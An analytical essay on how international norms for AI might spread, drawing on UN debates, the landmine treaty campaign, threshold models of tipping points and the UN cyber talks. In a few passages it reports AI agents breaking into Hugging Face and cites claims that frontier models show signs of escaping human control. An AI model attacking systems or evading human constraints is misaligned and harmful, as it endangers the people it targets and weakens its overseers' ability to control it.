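| China (Fu Cong) | Wants stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and promotes open-source models |

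Bengio and the three executives disagree about much, but all four asked for some form of incident reporting. China requested emergency response mechanisms, which are similar, and at around the same time it agreed with the United States on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. A duty to report therefore has the widest support of the proposals. It would provide evidence for later accusations, though it would not by itself forbid anything harmful.

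Amodei's proposed ban on AI for biological weapons looks most like a traditional prohibition, and it extends a norm that nearly everyone accepts. It would add little for states, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any method. It would mainly be useful for giving companies new duties, such as blocking users who ask a model for help with a pathogen.

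### Middle powers, UN bodies and religious leaders

Britain and France have permanent seats on the Security Council, but they trail so far behind the United States and China in AI that they act like middle powers. Their main asset is their ability to convene governments and companies. France hosted an AI summit in February 2025 and the G7 summit in June 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls France's invitation of AI executives to the G7 summit unprecedented. France also has its own AI industry to protect, including Mistral, which was among the guests.

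Smaller countries have also promoted norms on AI. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the group included leaders from Finland and Norway and asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. None of these countries leads in AI, so their rivals can hardly accuse them of protecting a lead. But they would also give up little, and a rule on frontier models would have little effect unless the countries where developers build them adopted it too.

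Middle powers often struggle to keep a project going because chairmanships rotate. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of guardrails for developers of advanced AI. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts the following month did not mention it.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out its proposed "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising platform because the United States, China and India all belong to it, but it works by consensus, and Britain will hold the chair for only a year.

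*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. One argument for this order is that developers could move to countries with looser rules if Britain legislated first. But Britain could more credibly ask other governments to bind their companies if it had already bound its own. The principle that "humans must keep control" also needs to be defined in detail, as negotiators have spent years trying to do for "meaningful human control" of weapons.

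UN bodies have the widest platform. Shortly before the September debate, the secretary-general, António Guterres, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as three existential threats. The UN's scientific panel can provide evidence, as it did in its published account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new UN Global Dialogue gives every member state a place to discuss AI. UN staff will also still be there when a campaign has run out of money. But UN bodies cannot go much further than their members want. Guterres's term ends this month, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

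Religious leaders have an even longer time horizon, and followers in almost every country. Most founders of the 1787 British campaign against the slave trade, for example, were Quakers. The Vatican has been the most active on AI. Its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories, and leaders of several other faiths have since signed. Pope Francis told the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Pope Leo XIV, elected the next year, mentioned AI when explaining his choice of name.

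Religious leaders are probably most useful in arguments about dignity, such as those over autonomous weapons or machines that simulate love for lonely users. They have less to offer on how to test a model before release. The Rome Call also consists of principles such as transparency and inclusion, which would be hard to use to accuse anyone of a violation.

### The great powers

American officials oppose global governance of AI, but not all cooperation. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and urged governments to build their own expertise instead. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, presented a declaration that asks governments to see AI first as an opportunity. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty", the idea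 that a country's independence depends on its ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs.

This resistance has serious arguments behind it. AI changes faster than diplomats can rewrite a treaty, and a national regulator can correct a bad rule without asking 190 other governments. If nobody can check compliance, a global rule will mainly restrain the countries that obey it. Rivals could also use a world body to slow American companies down. These objections apply much more strongly to a permanent institution with broad powers than to a narrow ban or a duty to report accidents.

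President Trump has gone further than the officials. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he used those words at the General Assembly and had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". But his administration has treated some models as dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a voluntary 30-day review before the release of certain frontier systems. Later that month the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, reportedly because of a flaw in their safeguards. Anthropic had to switch the models off worldwide until the department lifted the ban on 30 June. These actions suggest the administration objects less to restricting AI than to letting other countries decide how to restrict it.

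Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the White House and its allies are isolated in wanting AI development to accelerate without government ground rules. But many of the leading labs are American, so the US government's refusal matters more than most other governments' would. China did not support the September appeal for binding measures either.

China's position is still more open. Its government does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). President Xi said in Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. At the Security Council, however, Fu used part of his speech to attack technology "cliques" and an unnamed power's "digital hegemony", and he urged countries to promote open-source models. Chinese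 companies publish many such models, so they also benefit commercially from this principle.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

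The essay is better evidence than a speech at the UN, because party officials are among the journal's main readers and Chinese diplomats gain little from it. It shows that the party is willing to have its members discuss loss of control as a real danger. But it does not commit China to anything, and party journals sometimes publish ideas that never become policy. A decision by Beijing to restrict a Chinese model that its developer wanted to publish would be stronger evidence.

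### Open models and access for poorer countries

Delangue gave the Security Council the main argument against leaving powerful AI to a few careful companies. He thinks the biggest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers outmatch defenders and a few companies or countries outmatch everybody else. If only some organisations have the best models, the others can't defend themselves or check what those organisations claim. Delangue also warned that science-fiction imagery feeds public fear and should not drive decisions. AI agents had attacked his own company, Hugging Face, so it is hard to dismiss him as complacent, but the company also makes its money from open models.

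Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos Preview model shows why the concern is reasonable. The company withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws, and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today published an objection to a private company making this choice without a government mandate or international oversight. Even people who agree with Anthropic's decision might not want the company to keep making such decisions.

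The disagreement is about whether equal access helps defenders more than attackers. A hospital could use an open model to find holes in its own software, but criminals could use the same model to find holes in the software of a thousand hospitals, some of which will be slow to fix them. Nobody can withdraw an open model if attackers turn out to gain more. Delangue's request for full records of what agents did in an incident avoids part of this problem, because companies can share them without publishing a model's weights.

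Many poorer countries worry more about being left out. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) studied 327 policy documents and press releases from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the G20. It found that the African Union asserts control over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates. The American cut-off in June will have strengthened the fear of dependence. Even President Macron of France, who welcomed the admission that frontier models can be dangerous, called the cut-off "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

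These countries do not oppose restrictions in general. Liberia's ambassador warned during the same UN week that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe. But they are likely to resist a rule that restrains newcomers and lets the leaders keep their advantage. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dealt with a similar complaint by promising its members help with civilian nuclear power, though many of them think the nuclear-armed states have not kept their side of the bargain. Promoters of an AI norm could offer access to models for medicine or cyber defence, and training for regulators. Turobov and colleagues argue that regional bodies already use such help, instead of punishment, to get members to comply.

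### Can a company promote a rule that binds its rivals?

Altman and Amodei understand the technology and can get a meeting with almost any government. Their motives are harder to judge, because the norms they support could also help their companies. A large lab can pay for extensive safety tests that a small competitor could not afford. A duty to monitor users would be worse for developers of open-weight models, who lose control of a model once people download it. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he was describing.

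A norm can still succeed when its promoters are self-interested. In 1977 the United States forbade its companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that European competitors could still pay bribes and sometimes deduct them from their taxes. They had a selfish reason to want the same rule for their rivals, and the American government pressed for an international one until the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, signed a convention in 1997. Since American companies were already bound by the rule, nobody could accuse them of asking others to give up bribery while planning to continue it themselves.

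By that standard the AI companies' record is mixed. Anthropic gave up revenue when it held back Mythos Preview. On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Trump then singled him out by name in a post about the government's "criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. People who only wanted publicity could have sought it more safely. But the companies have kept building stronger models while asking governments to restrain them, and they say competition leaves them no choice. Bengio told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they wanted to.

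The companies' excuse is fair for a single lab, which might lose its lead to someone less careful if it slowed down alone. The excuse is weaker for the group, because Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's call, so three of the competitors say they would prefer to move more slowly. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the fears overblown, but he has a commercial interest too. A company is most believable when it adopts a rule before its rivals do and lets outsiders check its compliance. Even then, someone else should write the rule, because small details in a test or threshold can determine which competitor it hurts.

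### Can a norm spread without a champion?

In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, norms start with entrepreneurs, but some AI policies seem to have spread without any obvious ones. *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), a paper for the British International Studies Association's June conference, notes that more than 60 countries have published national AI policies since 2016, over two dozen of them in the developing world. According to the paper, this happened without a push from international organisations. It combines process tracing, which reconstructs how each decision came about, with software that sorts large numbers of documents by topic.

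It is hard to prove that nobody pushed for a norm. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes lawmakers in different countries borrowing from one another through conferences, committees, think tanks and direct contact, with no single body in charge. But Gasser also calls the OECD's AI principles influential and lists corporate lobbying among the ways approaches spread. A country with no obvious champion for a norm may therefore still have worked from someone else's template.

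Even if the paper is right, a national AI policy is easy to spread. Most governments hope that AI will bring investment and expertise, and publishing a policy does not oblige them to criticise anyone. A prohibition requires them to give something up and to object when others break it, so it probably needs a promoter more. Once one country has a rule, such as one on chatbots that pass themselves off as human, lawmakers elsewhere could still help it spread by copying its wording.

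## Winning enough states: the landmine campaign and the arithmetic of tipping points

Campaigners with a clear rule and a credible promoter still have to win over governments, and they rarely win them all. The ban on anti-personnel mines is the best-known case of a norm that spread without the strongest states. These mines are small explosives that go off when a person steps on them or touches a wire, and they can stay live for decades after a war. Six organisations began campaigning for a ban in 1992, and a treaty banning the mines came into force in March 1999 without the United States, Russia or China.

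### How campaigners won the ban

Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some fitted artificial limbs or cleared minefields, so they knew the problem from their own work. Their coordinator, Jody Williams, built a loose network that grew to about a thousand groups. Each group lobbied its own government in its own way, but they all demanded a complete ban on using, making, storing and transferring landmines.

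The groups also collected evidence. The Red Cross, whose surgeons treated many of the wounded, estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Newspapers printed photographs of amputees, many of them farmers and children, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in front of cameras. The pictures and casualty figures made mines a concern for health and aid officials as well as defence ministries. Campaigners also often repeated an estimate that more than 100 million mines were in the ground, which many clearance specialists later thought was far too high. The casualty figures were better evidence of harm because doctors could count their patients.

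In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price describes how the campaigners reversed the burden of proof. Normally, when an army says it needs a weapon, critics have to show that it doesn't, which is difficult without the army's records. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, found that mines had seldom made much military difference. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Governments that wanted to keep mines now had to explain why. The tactic probably worked because mines were only modestly useful, whereas an army could have justified keeping a weapon it relied on more heavily.

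By then some governments had acted alone. The United States had suspended exports of the mines in 1992, and Belgium had outlawed them in 1995. But most diplomats expected any global rule to come from the CCW, which works by consensus. The mines protocol its members adopted in May 1996 fell far short of a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that many people considered the protocol the strictest agreement possible at the time. Both later took part in the treaty negotiations on behalf of the Red Cross.

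Canada then invited states that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. Fifty attended in October 1996 and, as Maresca (2009) recounts, committed to working for a treaty as soon as possible. In the closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign one. This surprised the delegates, but the UN secretary-general, the president of the Red Cross and the campaign supported the idea at once. Supporters now had a deadline and a way to negotiate without giving their opponents a veto.

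Austria circulated a draft within weeks. Governments then disagreed about verification, and some wanted a complex system like the chemical weapons treaty's. The Red Cross favoured independent investigations of credible reports that someone had used mines, but urged governments not to let the issue delay the ban. It argued that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification. Putting the norm before verification made it possible to meet Axworthy's deadline, but left fewer ways to catch violators.

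In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that had endorsed this declaration could vote at the drafting conference in Oslo that September, where a two-thirds majority could decide any issue on which states failed to reach consensus. A government that wanted to weaken the text therefore had to publicly endorse a comprehensive ban first, and even then it could not block the others.

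The Oslo conference opened the day after Princess Diana's death, with the press watching closely. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused both, along with another state's request to use mines "under exceptional circumstances" and an Australian proposal to exempt mines that could harm only combatants. Refusing the American requests kept the United States out of the treaty, but many armies could have named a border as dangerous as Korea's, so one exception would probably have led to others. The final text had a rule simple enough for anyone to repeat, that members must never use anti-personnel mines.

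On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009). Williams, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, gives the number as 121, as do Maslen and Herby. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it there, formally agreeing to be bound. The treaty needed forty ratifications to come into force. It received the fortieth in September 1998 and took effect on 1 March 1999.

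### How many states were enough

Finnemore and Sikkink cite the landmine campaign to support their estimate that tipping usually takes at least a third of states. They write that 60 states, about a third of the total, supported the ban by May 1997, and that a cascade followed in which 124 states ratified the treaty in December. Only three states had in fact ratified by then. Maslen and Herby give 124 as the number of *signatories* at the end of April 1998, when eleven states had ratified. The error doesn't undermine the claim that support spread quickly, but a state that has only signed has promised much less than one that has ratified, so counts of supporters should separate the two.

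Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the cascade began earlier than the usual theory suggests. The table gives some of the counts behind this argument.

| Date | States | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Statements or policies in favour of a ban |
| October 1995 | 21 | The same |
| March 1996 | 26 | The same |
| April 1996 | 34 | The same |
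| October 1996 | 50 | Full participants at the first Ottawa conference |
| June 1997 | 97 | Signatures on the Brussels declaration |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signatures on the treaty |
| December 1998 | 130 | The same, with those added over the next year |

The ban gained just over one supporter a month in the nineteen months to March 1996, more than three a month from then until October, and nearly six a month between October 1996 and June 1997. Petrova places the tipping point in April 1996, when Canada said it would hold a separate meeting. Twenty-nine states, or 15 percent, then supported an immediate ban.

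Support for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, started growing quickly at a similar level. Eight states favoured an international agreement in September 2006, and about 30 did by the time Norway announced separate talks that November. Ninety-four signed the treaty two years later.

These counts have weaknesses. Attending a conference is easier than signing a treaty, and governments that have already decided to support a ban may wait for a conference to say so, which bunches announcements together. Promoters of the cluster munitions treaty deliberately followed the landmine example, so the two cases are not independent. The one-third estimate is no firmer, since Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis and illustrate it with only women's suffrage and landmines. They also suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough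 sign of critical mass. That works badly for landmines, because the fortieth ratification came nine months after most of the world's governments had signed.

Even support from many states may not be enough to secure a treaty. In 2026, 98 states, about half of the world's total, wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons but could not get a mandate to negotiate one. The landmine coalition was barely half that size when it set a date for signing its treaty, but its opponents could not veto that decision.

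### Critical states, and why the ban spread without the great powers

A ban that only countries without mines had joined would have protected few people. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore argue that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot fully achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France both produced landmines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 mattered more than that of a country that had none. A state can also be critical because others respect it. South Africa under Nelson Mandela influenced many governments, especially in Africa, and a South African diplomat, Jakob Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference.

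By the first of these tests, the United States, Russia and China were critical too. China and Russia probably held more than half of the world's stockpiled mines. But the harm was spread across many countries. More than 100 governments had mines in their arsenals, and about 70 countries had them in the ground, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty*. If a government in southern Africa gave up mines, people there were safer whatever the United States or China did. Each new member therefore reduced the harm, and most members gave up a weapon they could manage without.

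Petrova goes further and argues that the norm spread partly *because* the great powers opposed it. Their absence let other governments lead, and campaigners praised those leaders more than they shamed the governments that held out. Finnemore and Sikkink, by contrast, expect governments in a norm cascade to join mainly to fit in with their peers. Petrova's argument fits Canada, which could hardly have led the campaign if the United States had already been running it. It fits less well with the dozens of governments that joined in 1997 with no hope of leading, which may have joined simply because the treaty required little of them. Williams gives a similar account to Petrova's, crediting small and middle powers that worked with civil society.

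The ban had an uneven effect on the states that stayed out. In 1998 the Clinton administration promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and to join the treaty by 2006 if it could find alternatives, but its successor dropped the plan to join. Russia laid mines in Chechnya in 1999. Other states kept joining the treaty, and 162 had accepted it twenty years after the signing, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

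### Granovetter's threshold model

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote in 1998 that scholars had evidence of tipping points but no theory of why norms tip. The sociologist Granovetter had already described one possible mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It studies choices whose costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others make the same choice, such as whether to join a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the share of the group that has to act before that person will.

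In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the only change were that the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one person. A newspaper would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

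In general, let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) the share that has joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r.

The outcome can therefore depend on the spread of thresholds as well as their average. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just above.

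The same arithmetic shows why it helps when supporters move together. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the riot stalls at about one person. But if an organiser gets the fifteen most willing people to step forward at once, one more joins, because about 16 people have thresholds of 15 or less. The total then rises to 18, to 24 and to nearly half the group, until almost everyone has joined. A conference with a signing date can have this effect on governments. A clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until forty states have ratified it can do the same, because no government then has to be bound alone.

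Granovetter's model also lets some people count for more than others. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. If 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd are already rioting, and friends count double, the perceived share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Critical states can influence others similarly. For many African governments, South Africa's decision would have counted for more than Norway's.

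The model is a limited guide to diplomacy because it takes thresholds as given, while campaigners spend most of their effort trying to lower them, for example by showing generals that mines are of little use. It also allows only two choices, whereas a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. And nobody can measure a government's threshold in advance, since an official who promises to join "once others do" may never intend to. But the model explains why no single fraction can be the tipping point for every norm. A campaign may stall because it lacks just a few governments willing to go next. If it succeeds, many of the governments that joined may care little about the norm and have joined because others had. Cascades can also run in reverse if members leave because others have left, which is one reason the withdrawals from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 alarmed its supporters.

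### Tipping points in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can vary the number of committed supporters and keep everything else nearly the same. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and didn't know the group's size. Each group soon settled on one name.

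The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members, and the old name survived. By the last round, on average, only 6 percent of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the ordinary participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The tipping point was therefore somewhere between 21 and 25 percent.

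This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but diplomats can't use it to work out how many states they need. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal, and in their model it changes with how many past encounters people take into account. Their participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, so they lost nothing by giving up the old name once enough partners had switched, whereas a government that gives up a weapon loses whatever benefit the weapon provided. The researchers simulated people with a bias towards the old convention and found that only a slightly larger minority was needed, but a mild bias is a poor model of a general staff that believes it needs mines to hold a border.

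A deeper difference is that the incentives can run in opposite directions. As more people use the new name, those who keep using the old one lose more. But when other states give up a weapon, the last country that has it may gain an advantage. Governments also differ enormously in power, and an election can remove a committed one, whereas the confederates were ordinary players who never changed their minds.

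*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes closer to the choice that states face, because its participants had to weigh the benefit of leaving a norm against the cost of standing out. Many groups kept a norm after it had become harmful to them, and they did better when something helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. Campaigners may therefore need to persuade each government of the benefits and also show it that other governments see them.

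### When a coalition without the great powers is enough

A coalition can judge whether it needs the great powers by asking how much harm would remain if every willing state obeyed the rule and the others ignored it. Much of the harm from landmines would disappear, but most of the harm from the most advanced AI models would remain, because a few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Mines also injure people near where they are laid, while people in any country can misuse a dangerous model published in another.

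Countries also have less incentive to join a ban on harmful AI uses than they had to join the landmine ban. The United States gained little from Canada's decision to give up landmines, but a country that kept developing AI without limits while its rivals held back might gain customers and a military lead. Each country that joined could therefore make it more tempting for others to stay out.

A coalition of other countries would still have some leverage that the landmine campaign lacked. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. These countries are critical to a rule on frontier AI even if they never build a leading model. But they depend on American protection, so they would be reluctant to defy Washington. Countries with large markets could also jointly require safeguards from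 any company that wants to sell there. That would put pressure on companies that charge for access to their models, but much less on developers who give the weights away.

A broad coalition can do more about harmful uses that need only cheap, widely available models. For instance, many governments and companies can run networks of fake people, so each country that stops removes some of the harm, as each country that gave up landmines did. The landmine campaign's strategy of a strict text, no exceptions and a fixed signing date is best suited to these uses. For frontier models, a narrower rule that the United States and China both accept would probably prevent more harm than a strict one that neither accepts.

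## Choosing a forum: the UN cyber talks and the first UN talks on AI

Supporters of a norm have to choose where to negotiate it, and that choice affects who takes part, who can block a text and whether anyone checks that governments comply. The landmine campaign escaped a consensus rule by leaving the existing disarmament talks. Governments that wanted rules on hacking stayed in the UN and accepted consensus, and have negotiated on and off since 1998. Their talks are probably the best precedent for a UN agreement on AI, because in both fields the technology is hard to inspect, private companies run most of it, and the strongest countries use it against one another.

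### From a Russian resolution to a permanent body

In 1998 Russia put a resolution on information security before the UN General Assembly, which adopted it without a vote. Russia wanted a treaty to limit "information weapons". The United States, which had the most advanced ones, preferred to apply existing law. It also suspected that Moscow wanted international approval for controlling what Russians could read.

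The General Assembly assigned the subject to a series of small expert groups, whose members came from 15 to 25 governments and worked by consensus. The first group failed to reach agreement. In 2013 a later group, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, accepted that international law applies to what states do online. In 2015 experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the Assembly called on all states to be guided by them.

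The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks and that the laws of war cover cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimise turning cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly raised similar objections. The eleven norms remained in place because the dispute was about how the law applied and nobody had proposed withdrawing them.

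In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, and the United States proposed another small expert group. The Assembly approved the first by 119 votes to 46 and the second by 138 to 12, so at least 64 countries must have voted for both. Many diplomats feared that the two groups would write rival rules, but both endorsed the existing norms, the open group in March 2021 and the expert group in May. The expert group got past the dispute of 2017 partly by noting that the laws of war apply only in armed conflict and do not encourage it. The open group also allowed countries that had not helped write the norms to endorse them.

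A second open group met from 2021 to 2025, continuing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, creating the UN's first permanent body on the subject. Diplomats call this body the Global Mechanism.

### The Global Mechanism's first session

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It will hold a plenary each year for four years and a review conference in the fifth. Between plenaries, two smaller groups will discuss threats to critical infrastructure and help for countries with weak defences. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

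The July session made modest progress by adopting agendas for 2026 and 2027. Delegates had failed to agree on one in March, when Iran and Russia asked for changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The old disagreement over a treaty continued. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, as namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. China presented a paper on "digital sovereignty", an extension of its earlier principle of cyber sovereignty, according to the Hindi service of the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026).

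Delegates also argued about who may attend. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and any single government could block an organisation without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that many of the excluded groups run networks or investigate attacks, so they know things that the diplomats don't. The chair consulted the objecting states, but they did not change their minds.

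Members of a permanent body don't have to argue every few years about what should replace it, but they also lose a deadline. EU Cyber Direct thinks the earlier working group produced agreed texts because it was running out of time. The landmine campaign used a signing date to create the same pressure. The review conference may be too far off to do this. Global Partners Digital (2026) also warns that progress will be slow if members treat consensus as unanimity.

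AI is already on the new body's agenda. Several governments called it a force multiplier that finds software flaws and writes convincing fraudulent messages, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Some delegations asked the body not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. A norm against AI-assisted hacking could therefore start in this body as an interpretation of rules states have already accepted, but a norm on how companies release models would need another forum.

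### Three of the eleven norms

The best-known norm is meant to protect a country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid or hospitals, from other states. It covers only activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its service to the public, and only when that activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". An accuser therefore has to show intent and know what the law requires. Only 37 states have published their view of how international law applies online, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

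Another norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. It matters most when a government tolerates criminal gangs. According to the 2021 expert group, a government that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it, but need not monitor every network. A government can therefore usually say that it did not know or could not act.

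A third norm protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims recover. Under it, states should not harm these teams' systems or use their own teams to attack anyone. The norm closely resembles the old rule against attacking medical staff. It is the easiest of the three to apply because it names a specific group and does not depend on a wider legal dispute.

### What states have done since 2015

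The table lists some of the main known attacks on infrastructure since the experts agreed on the norms. Every government in the last column denies responsibility.

| Date | Target | Effect | Government accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours | Russia |
| May 2017 | Computers worldwide (WannaCry) | Disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts | North Korea |
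| June 2017 | Ukrainian firms and agencies, then companies worldwide (NotPetya) | About $10 billion in damage, by an American estimate | Russia |
| February 2022 | Viasat satellite modems | Cut Ukrainian communications as the invasion began, and remote control of 5,800 German wind turbines | Russia |
| July 2022 | Albanian government services | Forced many public services offline | Iran |
| Revealed 2023–24 | American power, water and transport networks (Volt Typhoon) | Hidden access, with no known disruption | China |
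| December 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant | Damaged control equipment without causing a blackout | Russia |

These cases show how much the wording excludes. NotPetya was close to a clear violation, because its makers designed it to destroy data and aimed it at a country's businesses and public bodies. WannaCry did more harm to hospitals, but nobody has shown that its makers meant to hit them. Volt Typhoon is the most worrying case for the future. American agencies believe the intruders were preparing to disrupt services in a war, but they had damaged nothing, so the norm arguably did not apply. The United States, like China, has been suspected of such preparations. In 2019 The New York Times reported that it had placed code inside Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied this.

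Judged only by how countries have behaved, the norm against attacking infrastructure has done badly. It depends on restraint by the countries best able to carry out such attacks, and at least three of them appear to have broken it or prepared to break it. Known attacks are an incomplete measure, though, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected. Fear of retaliation may explain the small number of deaths better than any norm does.

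### Do public accusations work?

Governments used to keep quiet about who had hacked them, partly to protect their intelligence sources. They now accuse each other publicly, often in groups. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries jointly accused three Chinese companies of supporting the hacking of telecoms networks.

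There is little sign that accusing states of cyberattacks has stopped them from carrying out more. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts, but none has stood trial, and the attack on Viasat came sixteen months after the charges. In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, becoming the first country to do so over a cyberattack, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days, hackers hit Albania's border control system.

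Accusations can still be useful. When agencies publish technical details of an intrusion, companies can look for the same intruder in their own networks. Joint statements also make it harder to dismiss a charge as one rival's propaganda. But the accusers are nearly always the United States and its allies, and few governments in Africa, Asia or Latin America have joined them. Objections from uninvolved countries, which would be better evidence of a shared norm, are therefore rare.

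### The 2015 US-China accord

The strongest claim that a cyber norm changed conduct concerns theft for commercial gain, such as stealing a firm's designs and giving them to a competitor. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. The United States had threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit. In November, the G20's leaders accepted the same rule.

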